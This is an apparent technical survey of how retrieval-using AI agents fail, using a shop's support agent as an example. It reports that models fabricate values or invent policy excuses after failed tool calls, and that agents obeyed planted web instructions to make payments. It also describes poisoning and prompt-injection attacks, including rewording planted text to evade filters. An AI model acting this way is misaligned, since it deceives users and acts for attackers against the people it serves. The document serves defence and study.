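Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to correct a mistake. Their data suggest a slightly different problem, which is that agents seldom went back to check a claim they had already accepted. When they did, they usually corrected it. Among runs with the warning, an agent visibly accepted a false claim and later found independent evidence in only 23, and it dropped the claim in 17 of these. With so few cases, this interpretation is tentative.

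The warning also led agents to make 1.8 more tool calls per question on average and use about 25% more tokens. A model that graded the answers rated all ten agents' answers slightly less useful with the warning. Turning on explicit reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, lowered the share of runs in which the agent was fooled by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models tested.

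### Whether the agent can check the claim

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for security flaws in software and consult a database of 8,651 articles on earlier flaws. They added one false article for each of 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. They then measured whether the false claim changed the agent's plan, which is more serious than the agent repeating the claim in an answer.

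Whether the agent adopted a claim depended on the evidence it had for checking it:

- When the program code in front of the agent contradicted the claim, agents almost always rejected it.
- When only general knowledge could settle the matter, the result depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted.
- When the claim concerned the behaviour of outside software that the agent couldn't observe, agents almost always adopted it.

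Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all three false claims about well-documented real vulnerabilities. It adopted all seven about recent vulnerabilities that involved software behaviour it couldn't observe. It rejected the one other claim about a recent vulnerability, which concerned the database software Redis and which an earlier model had adopted.

The split between 0% and 100% is less clean than it looks. The researchers grouped the claims partly by whether the agents had adopted them, so the groups describe the results more than they predict them. They used only one false claim per vulnerability, and in some of the tests on practice challenges they removed correct articles that would have competed with the false one. The general pattern is still plausible and fits the earlier finding that models readily follow a single false sentence.

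The support agent can easily use the order lookup to check a forum comment saying that order 4471 never arrived. A comment that kettles don't need descaling contradicts what most models have learned. A comment about a recall announced yesterday is more dangerous, because there may be nothing about it in the retailer's files or the model's training data.

### Restricting who can write

The most direct defence is to keep strangers' text out of the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to this. In 42 of the 64 attack papers it covers, the attack starts by planting something in the stored knowledge. Only four of the 56 defence papers address that stage, by controlling what enters or by tracing a bad answer to its source.

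A retailer can do much of this with ordinary permissions. Only policy staff should be able to edit the policy index, and the agent should use only that index for questions about refunds. Reviews and forum posts can go into a second index, which the agent searches only for customers' experiences with a product. This separation is more reliable than asking the model to prefer official pages, because the agent never retrieves strangers' comments when it answers a refund question. The separation doesn't help if someone takes over an employee's account, so a second person should approve changes to rules that involve money.

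The equivalent on the open web is to block sites with user-written content. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Co-STORM by excluding eight such sites. The agent retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search more to make up for the missing pages. Its reports had an average of 12.9 citations instead of 14.9, and their average quality score from an automatic grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

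According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the score fell by only 0.04 points. The researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it may miss what readers lose when first-hand accounts are removed. For example, a forum may be the only place that mentions that a kettle's lid tends to leak after six months. The test covered just one agent, and an attacker could still use any editable page outside the eight blocked sites.

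### Recording where each passage came from

A provenance record is useful when a team can't exclude outside text. It should identify the account that wrote each passage, not just the site. An anonymous comment on a respected forum benefits from the forum's search ranking and reputation, and Luo and colleagues point out that this gets it past defences that score whole sites by their authority.

A record of who wrote each passage also helps after an attack. If the retailer finds one false recall notice, it can find and remove everything the same account wrote, then use the traces to identify customers who received answers based on those passages. However, provenance can't establish whether a statement is true, because an honest employee can make a mistake and a stranger can be right about a recall.

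### Filtering suspicious text

Filters are designed to recognise planted text by its form. One common measure is perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Early attacks often produced garbled text with high perplexity. But when Zhang and colleagues compared 300 user-written snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, the planted text was slightly more fluent. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore delete genuine comments first.

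They also tried and failed to detect an attack from the finished report. A report that contained the invented product closely resembled the clean report on the same question, more so than clean reports on different questions within a topic resembled one another. This comparison overstates the difficulty of detection, since different questions naturally produce different reports. But detection is still difficult because a false recommendation may change just one sentence in a long text.

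More elaborate filters did better against PoisonedRAG. TRIS, the system that Bin Munir and colleagues developed, sits between the retriever and the model and can apply three checks:

1. It computes new embeddings for the retrieved passages with a different model, sorts them into groups and keeps the largest group.
2. It removes passages whose opening matches the question too closely.
3. It can ask a language model whether a passage contradicts what the model already believes.

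By default, TRIS uses the third check only when the first two disagree. This reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, accuracy remained 16 points lower than without an attack, which the researchers attribute to the filter discarding good evidence for questions that need several articles.

Attackers who know about the filter can partly avoid it. When the researchers reworded the planted texts, the attack succeeded for 32% of the questions from Natural Questions. Running the third check every time reduced this to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test attackers who also know which embedding model or thresholds the filter uses.

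The checks also rest on assumptions that may not hold for a retailer. Keeping the largest group of passages works only if genuine passages outnumber false ones. Comparing a passage with what the model learned in training, like answering with and without documents, is of little use for a shop's own rules. Filters are therefore reasonable to add for general product information, but the shop still needs to control who can edit its policy.

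### Why five copies are not five witnesses

Another approach is to limit the effect of any false passages that are retrieved. RobustRAG, a method from Xu and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one false passage can't affect how the model interprets the others. The method can guarantee a correct answer to some questions if the number of false passages stays below a limit. On one question set, the guarantee covered 69–71% of questions in multiple-choice form and 31–38% in open-ended form. Separating the passages makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several of them, such as a rule and its exception.

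Genuine sources can outvote planted ones when there are enough of them. Luo and colleagues built a test with invented products, one of which was clearly the best, and added three planted pages promoting a weaker one. With 18 genuine pages per product category, none of the three models they tested chose the weaker product. With six, the models made it their first choice in 6% of runs. These rates are far lower than in the HAE-GEO test, but they count only first choices, while HAE-GEO counted any favourable mention.

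A vote is only meaningful if the sources are independent. Suppose the agent finds five pages saying that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle. Before reading them, it puts the chance of a recall at 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an independent page would report a recall with a probability of 0.8 if there had been one and 0.2 if there hadn't. Each such page then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If all five writers investigated separately, the odds become

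(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024/9

which is a probability of about 99%. If four of the pages merely copied the fifth, they would say the same thing whether or not it was right. They add nothing, and the odds are

(1/9) × 4 = 4/9

or a probability of about 31%. If an attacker wrote the original and would have done so in any case, even that page is no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

Suppose a sixth, independent page says there has been no recall, and is reliable enough to divide the odds of a recall by 4. An agent that treats the first five pages as independent still puts the probability of a recall at about 97%. An agent that recognises four of them as honest copies of the fifth counts one source on each side and returns to 10%.

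Copies are difficult to recognise. A system can look for similar wording, shared photographs, links to the same original and accounts that post at the same time. Counting websites isn't enough, since one person can publish on several. Searching can also create false agreement. If one page introduces an unusual claim and the agent searches for that claim, the results will consist of pages that mention it.

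Luo and colleagues tested a defence against this last problem. The planted pages in this experiment promoted a made-up quality measure on which a weaker product scored well. Whenever the agent searched for a term that only one site had mentioned, the system labelled the resulting pages as depending on a single source. It told the model not to base its conclusion on a claim that only such pages supported. With the defence, the weaker product came first in 15% of runs instead of 20%, and the agent still chose the best product in every run without planted pages. But when two sites mentioned the measure, the rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, which could be chance.

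### Testing the claim itself

The number of pages that repeat a claim matters less if the agent can test it. Park and colleagues told their agents to separate claims they could verify from the available files from claims about software they couldn't observe. In five practice challenges where the agents had previously adopted the false claim every time, adoption fell to zero or nearly zero. The agents had program code to check claims against, and the instruction would have helped less where no such evidence was available.

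Asking for caution can also make an agent indecisive. In the experiment with the made-up quality measure, Luo and colleagues prompted the agent to rely only on claims with several independent sources. This lowered the share of runs in which the weaker product came first from 20% to 8.8%. But without planted pages, it also lowered the share of runs in which the agent chose the best product from 100% to 86%, mostly because the agent declined to choose.

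A better design gives the agent a source to check claims against. The support agent can verify a delivery in the order system and a refund deadline in the policy table. For recalls, the retailer could connect the agent to the manufacturer's official notices or a government database, and have the surrounding program consult that source whenever a recall comes up instead of letting the model decide whether to check. HAE-GEO suggests that this check should be automatic, because agents rarely rechecked a claim after accepting it.

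Some claims will still be impossible to check when the customer asks. Park and colleagues recommend looking for more evidence or passing the decision to a person whenever a plan depends mainly on such a claim. For the retailer, the right response depends on what happens if the claim is false. The agent can tell a customer that some reviewers find the kettle noisy, as long as it gives the source. It should not refund every buyer because of a recall that only a forum mentions, but it shouldn't dismiss the report either. The kettle might be dangerous, so an employee should contact the manufacturer.

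## Calling tools and reporting their failures

The agent can find out from the order system whether a parcel arrived, but only if it queries the system correctly and recognises when a query has failed. It can choose the wrong tool, fill in the arguments incorrectly, misread the response or act on it incorrectly, and any of these mistakes can lead to a wrong refund.

### Choosing the tool and filling in the arguments

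The model picks a tool by comparing the request with the tool names and descriptions in its context. A customer who writes "I just want a kettle that works" probably wants an exchange. If the agent calls the refund tool, the call succeeds but the customer gets the wrong thing. Sinha and colleagues also list cases where an agent skips a necessary call, makes an unnecessary one or sends several conflicting calls at once.

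Developers define a tool's arguments in a schema, a formal list of each argument and the type of value it accepts. The program can then reject "forty-five dollars" where the tool needs a number, but not order number 4417 when the customer meant 4471, because both numbers have the right format. To catch this error, the program has to check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. If both orders are hers, the agent should name the item and ask her to confirm.

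Some tools accept invalid arguments without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific databases. Eleven of them mishandled at least one request while reporting success. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large.

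The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine of these APIs with one filter name changed. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. When the program rejected every argument that wasn't on the API's published list, the rate fell to 21.0%. This check takes little work, but it misses typos in the value of a correctly named filter, and three of the APIs ignored filters with such typos without returning an error.

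### Misreading the payload

A long payload gives the model more chances to pick the wrong value. If order 4471 includes a $7 delivery fee, the payload may contain both the $52 total and the $45 item price. An agent that refunds $52 instead of $45 has used a real number from the right order, so a check that only looks for the number in the payload will pass it.

Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, sorted the failures of customer-service agents into four categories:

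- **Domain policy violation:** the agent does something the rules forbid or skips a required step.
- **Incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs:** it takes the wrong value from a payload, miscounts the items or assigns a value to the wrong one.
- **Contextual misinterpretation and hallucination:** it misunderstands the request, as in the exchange example.
- **Incomplete fulfilment or early stopping:** it handles only part of a request, or gets the customer's confirmation and never carries out the action.

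The main test was a simulated shop with 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 43.5% of attempts, but in all five attempts on only 20.9% of tasks. FAMA adds helper models, chosen according to the agent's most common errors. It barely changed the average success rate (44.2%) but raised the share of tasks with five successes to 27.0%. The average rose more for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 17.2% to 34.6%.

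The researchers seem to have chosen the helpers based on failures on the same tasks they used for testing, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. They also excluded reasoning models from the main comparison. All the models had particular trouble with policy violations and misunderstood requests. The best combinations of helpers repeated the customer's recent messages, extracted the relevant rules or did both. None included the helper that rewrites long tool outputs, which suggests that misreading those outputs wasn't the main obstacle in this shop.

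### What a model reports after a failed call

When a lookup returns nothing usable, the agent should say so. The preprint *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model fails to do this. Its benchmark has 1,024 items from 16 invented company systems, including banking, orders and stock control. Each item asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. The researchers forced the model to call the tool, which returned the same unusable payload however often the model tried. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

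A larger Gemini model sorted the replies into four kinds. Imagine that an order lookup reports success but gives the refundable amount as "#Zx!!". In an honest report, the model tells the customer that the lookup returned an unreadable value. In a fabrication, it presents an amount without a warning, whether it invents one or repeats "#Zx!!". A hedged reply gives a value with a warning. In an unfaithful refusal, the model withholds the amount for a false reason, such as having no access to refund data. The researchers counted two of these as dishonest:

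dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / (all trials with a failed tool)

The primary analysis covers 688 items. It excludes the other 336 because they asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model that said it couldn't access the information was telling the truth. On the 688 items, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, and all but one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported the failure.

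| Type of failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Success, with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Success, with malformed content | 23.3% |
| Stale | Success, with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | Success, without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Empty | Success, with no usable data | 8.1% |
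| Truncated | Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | An error status | 0.0% |
| Timeout | An error status | 0.0% |

Each row covers 86 items, so the overall rate weights the eight failures equally. A company whose tools mostly time out would see a lower rate than one whose tools often hide fields. The figures for redacted and corrupted values may also overstate the harm. A reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but it would mislead far fewer customers than an invented sum. Sethi and colleagues don't report the two separately.

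Without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.17% of replies were still dishonest. With the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, the rates ranged from 12.06% to 24.67%, although two of these tests used a different procedure and the full set of items. None of the nine frameworks examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) earlier described models that blame a nonexistent privacy or policy rule for an empty payload. Such refusals were rare in the newer benchmark. Some may also be hard to identify correctly. On questions outside a tool's purpose, a human reviewer checked a sample of ten responses that the automatic grader had labeled unfaithful refusals and rejected all ten labels.

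The most effective remedy was a prompt addition that required the model to write a line with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, improving 92 replies and making one worse. Instructions to verify the payload, without a status line, left rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. But their addition also lists what counts as failure, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text. This list closely matches the benchmark and may account for part of the improvement.

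The status line also helped with the three framework prompts, where between 3.56% and 6.09% of replies were still dishonest. A program can read the line and stop answers marked "FAILED". It should also stop answers without the line, since almost half of those contained fabrications. Every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so a retailer should also test the instruction on successful lookups to see how often it makes a model reject good data.

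The results partly replicated on three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI. All three fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often when told to rely on the tool, and less often when told to verify the payload, though one of these reductions could have been chance. These tests used only some of the prompts. The automatic grader came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked it on 30 replies.

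### Partial data and plausible numbers

Explicit errors gave less protection in a second experiment. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases. In each of 2,100 runs, the researchers set up one tool call to fail. When the tool reported an error, such as a timeout or a denied permission, between 6.1% and 15.3% of the final answers contained wrong or unsupported values, depending on the error. These figures include ordinary mistakes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0% in the other study.

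Partial results led to the highest fabrication rate, 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. Truncation had been almost harmless in the benchmark of Sethi and colleagues because it removed the value the question asked for, but here the remaining rows still looked like a complete answer.

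Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the same call returned, to check that the content was responsible for the fabrication. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication across all failures from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial results, since an agent that treats half a table as complete would not apply it.

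A program can sometimes detect a plausible but wrong number by sending extra queries. The check that Dip and colleagues used for counts relies on the identity

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records that meet the condition. If the retailer has 900 kettle orders and 12 customers reported cracks, the program should get 12 + 888 = 900. If the API ignores the filter for cracks, all three queries return 900, and 900 + 900 doesn't equal 900. The check fails to detect errors that affect all the counts consistently, for example when they all come from yesterday's copy of the database.

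This was tested on seven open models, using a catalogue whose faults produced wrong counts. Without the check, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Warning the model that the count had failed the check only reduced this to 70.1%. Also allowing it to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%, although one model's rate was still 59%. When the program withheld the suspect count and accepted only checked ones, 1.7% of the answers were wrong. On three GPT-5.6 models, the full method cut the rate from 70.2% to 0.5%.

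Most of the prevented errors became refusals rather than correct answers. If a quarter of the lookups were faulty, the system would answer about 67% of the questions, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Answering fewer questions to make fewer errors is worthwhile for refunds, where an employee can take over.

These findings also explain why error reports worked for Sethi and colleagues while warnings mostly failed here. The warnings came with a number the model could use, and the error reports did not. A tool should therefore withhold a value it can't verify instead of returning it with a warning.

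### Designing the tool's response

Suppose the support agent looks up order 4471 while the delivery company's system is down. The agent needs the delivery date to tell whether the customer reported the crack in time. The table compares two possible responses from the order tool.

| Information | Badly designed response | Well-designed response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | `status: ok` | `status: error`<br>`code: delivery_date_unavailable` |
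| Delivery date | `delivered: ""` | `missing: delivered_at` |
| Price | `total: 52` | `item_price: 45.00 USD`<br>`delivery_fee: 7.00 USD` |
| Age of the data | None | `order_updated_at: 2026-10-05T09:14Z`<br>`checked_at: 2026-10-05T11:30Z` |
| Completeness | `items: kettle` | `items: kettle`<br>`items_returned: 1 of 1` |
| Text from the customer | `info: Partner item, leave with neighbour` | `seller: partner`<br>`customer_note: leave with neighbour` |
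| Next step | None | `retry_after_seconds: 30`<br>`max_retries: 2`<br>`then: pass_to_employee` |

With the first response, the agent might treat the blank date as "not yet delivered" and tell the customer to wait for a kettle she already has. The second response keeps the verified price but reports that the lookup failed and which field is missing. It also separates the customer's note from the retailer's data, although a label alone won't stop the model from following instructions in the note.

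A tool's error message should be specific. In one of FAMA's examples, an agent tried to send a message to Frank and received the error "Sender or receiver does not exist". The mistake was in the sender's name, but the agent kept asking about Frank and tried his phone number and email address. An error naming the faulty field would probably have stopped these repeated attempts.

The response should contain both the time of the lookup and the record's own timestamp, because the lookup time doesn't show how old the record is. The tests on expired documents suggest that models make poor use of bare dates, so the program should return an error if the record's age exceeds a limit.

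A retailer often can't change a partner's tool, but it can put a small program between the tool and the model to turn empty fields, placeholders and values of the wrong type into explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues propose this, and their results suggest it would work, but they haven't tested it.

### Retrying without refunding twice

Whether a retry is sensible depends on the error. Kaynar and colleagues gave their supervising model a simple set of rules for this:

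- After a timeout or a temporary outage, retry once or twice, then try another source or report the failure.
- After a denied permission, don't retry.
- If the tool can't find an item, look up its correct name.
- If the data are malformed or incomplete, retry once, then treat them as unavailable.

In one experiment, each retry after a temporary fault had a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one of two retries would succeed was therefore 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and a third retry added only 12.5 percentage points. Retries never fixed permanent faults. The surrounding program should enforce a limit on retries by counting identical calls, because a model may keep repeating the same call.

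These rules are safe for lookups but not for refunds, because a refund tool that times out may already have sent the money. If a retailer issues 10,000 refunds a month and loses the confirmation for 0.5% of them, automatic retries would pay 50 customers twice a month. Kaynar and colleagues measured wrong answers, not duplicate payments, so their results don't show how often agents make this mistake.

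The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended action. The program creates the key when the agent first requests the refund and sends the same key with every attempt. The payment system stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of paying again.

The program has to create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. If the key were based only on the order number and amount, a customer with two cracked $45 kettles in one order would receive only one refund. The key should therefore identify the individual item and claim. If the payment system doesn't support such keys, the program should look up the refund's status after a timeout and pass the case to an employee if the status is still unclear.

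### Checks before the refund

Even a single refund can go to the wrong order. Before the program sends the request, it can check that the order belongs to the customer, that nobody has already refunded the item and that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid. It should reread these values from the order system instead of taking them from the model's summary. Sinha and colleagues also recommend a dry run, which shows what an action would change without carrying it out, though they haven't tested this method. An employee could then approve refunds above a certain amount.

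Some evidence supports checking final answers with ordinary code. Kaynar and colleagues' system searched the tool outputs for the answer's main values, recalculated some totals and asked the agent to revise when something didn't match. These checks, together with a second model that supervised the agent after errors, reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

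When tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent sums half a table, the result matches the rows it received, so the check passes. To detect the missing rows, the program needs the total row count, either in the tool's response or from a separate query.

### When a tool changes after approval

A correct call can also start doing something different when someone updates the tool. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server provides the tools, and the agent's software passes each tool's name, description and schema to the model. A person may approve the tool at this point, but its provider can change it later.

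In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) documented such a change in the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a repository-creation request containing only a name, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public by default and 1.4.0 makes it private. If a model writes the call for the newer version and an operator returns to the older one before the call runs, it would publish the code. The researchers reproduced this with the real software but intercepted the requests, so they didn't expose any code. They found a similar reversal in Microsoft's Azure server, where omitting an argument disabled public network access in one version but enabled it in the previous one.

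A refund tool could have the same problem. If the agent leaves out the amount, one version of the tool might refund only the damaged item and another the whole order. In the GitHub tests, stating `private: true` in the call kept its meaning the same in both versions. The retailer should require the agent to state the item, amount and currency in every refund request, even when the tool has defaults.

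Changes to MCP servers are common, though most may be harmless. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Over half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or web addresses. In 40.6%, something changed while the identifiers stayed the same, but this includes rewritten descriptions, which affected 36.4% of servers. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but registry data isn't enough to distinguish them from takeovers. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the study could not count changes to the tools themselves.

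Researchers call it a rug pull when a provider deliberately makes an approved tool harmful. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that current MCP software doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the software typically doesn't recheck the full definition before each call. A company can store a digital fingerprint of the approved definition and require new approval if the definition no longer matches it.

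A fingerprint won't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. Kim and Kang found such a change in DBHub, a database tool. In version 0.22.2, a call changed data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The retailer should stay on an exact software version where it can, and test each new version on invented orders before switching. It can't control the version of a partner's tool that runs on the partner's own servers, so it should repeat these tests regularly and compare the results.

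## Stopping retrieved text from acting as an instruction

Suppose the delivery note for order 4471 tells the agent to refund the customer's last five purchases. The lookup tool returns accurate data, but the agent may treat the note as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They showed that an attacker can steer an application built on a language model without interacting with it directly, by placing text where the application will fetch it.

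An instruction planted in retrieved text can trigger an action, rather than just corrupting an answer as a false recall notice would. An agent that can only summarise pages will at worst write a bad summary. If the agent can issue refunds, the same instruction may cost money, and if the agent copies the instruction into its memory, it may follow it again in a later session.

In principle, an order is easier to reject than a false claim. To reject a false claim that the manufacturer recalled a kettle, the agent has to find out whether the recall happened. It can ignore an order to issue a refund that appears in a delivery note without checking anything, because the person who wrote the note has no authority over refunds. But some text falls between an order and an ordinary claim. A review stating that the retailer automatically refunds everyone who bought a kettle in May contains no order,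 yet the agent may pay refunds if it believes the review.

### Why a model can obey a document

The model receives everything in the context, from the retailer's instructions to the tool payloads, as one sequence of tokens. The surrounding program usually inserts markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned in training to give them weight, and no rule outside the model forces it to. A sentence in a payload therefore influences the output through the same computation as a sentence in the retailer's instructions.

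Security engineers often compare this problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a shop's website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

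In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which stops a database from treating data as commands. He therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, the task may not suit a language model.

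Because models have no built-in distinction between orders and data, the design cannot guarantee that a model will keep them apart, but how often it fails has to be measured. A model might learn to separate them in training as well as it learns to separate French from English, which it does almost perfectly without a built-in distinction. Unlike with languages, however, attackers search for the rare cases in which a model mistakes data for an order.

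### What researchers have found on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for phrases typical of known attacks. They then used Gemini to classify each suspicious text by its purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as a request that AI assistants change their tone. Others were meant to promote a business, add certain context to summaries or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for an assistant to delete the user's files.

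The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the absolute increase could be small. The search would have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. Google found that the malicious examples were not very sophisticated and mostly seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

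The security company Forcepoint published ten cases in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes two texts meant to obtain payments, one of them for $5,000. Another was meant to delete what appear to be backups, one to obtain a secret key, and one to send an agent to a site's administration page. The remaining five were meant to suppress answers, promote a site or person, or otherwise interfere with the output. The text meant to obtain a key also mentions the kind of token that players hunt for in hacking contests, so it may have been part of an exercise.

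Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent taking a real action, but the evidence is only text on web pages, and no agent is documented as having acted on it. Sewani suspects organised tools because several sites use similar wording, though site owners could also have copied a well-known example. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

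Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, also tested whether agents would obey. One site posed as software documentation and, in text hidden from human visitors, presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step. Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports one outcome per model, so a model that refused might still pay on another attempt. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler research director said the attacker may have chosen small amounts to stay within agents' spending limits.

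The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained a false claim to be the official site and an instruction to rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the claim when they also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. As with planted falsehoods, having a reliable source to compare against made a large difference.

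Zscaler's evidence doesn't show that the campaigns caused financial harm, although an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that they did. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent sent it.

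TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a planted file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions to install malware and send away login tokens, but the company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. Its researchers then reproduced the attack with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The file had a name that such agents recognise as marking project instructions, so they treated it as coming from their operator. Training a model to ignore instructions in ordinary documents won't help if the surrounding program presents a stranger's file as the operator's.

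Planted instructions can also arrive with an agent's tools. Ox Security, which sells protection against such attacks, examined 542,207 open-source software components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions were involved in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. These percentages don't show how common the problem is among all servers or skills. Of the flagged servers, 82% were already malicious in the first version that Ox Security saw. Comparing a tool with the version a company approved would not have exposed these servers, because they had no harmless earlier version.

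### How well current models resist

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts.

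| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The test covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and draws on a collection of 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, after Claude models scored almost perfectly on an older test. The outside partners make the result more credible than an internal one, although Anthropic is still reporting on its own model. Because the attacks come from an existing collection, the figures are weaker evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to its responses.

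The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Even a rate of 0.2% gives about 18% over 100 attempts.

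Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would predict more than 99% for 100 attempts. A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work on half the tasks and work 2% of the time on the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task now succeed with a probability of only

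½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43

The formula therefore overstates the risk when an attacker repeats similar attacks on a mix of easy and hard tasks. It can understate the risk when the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

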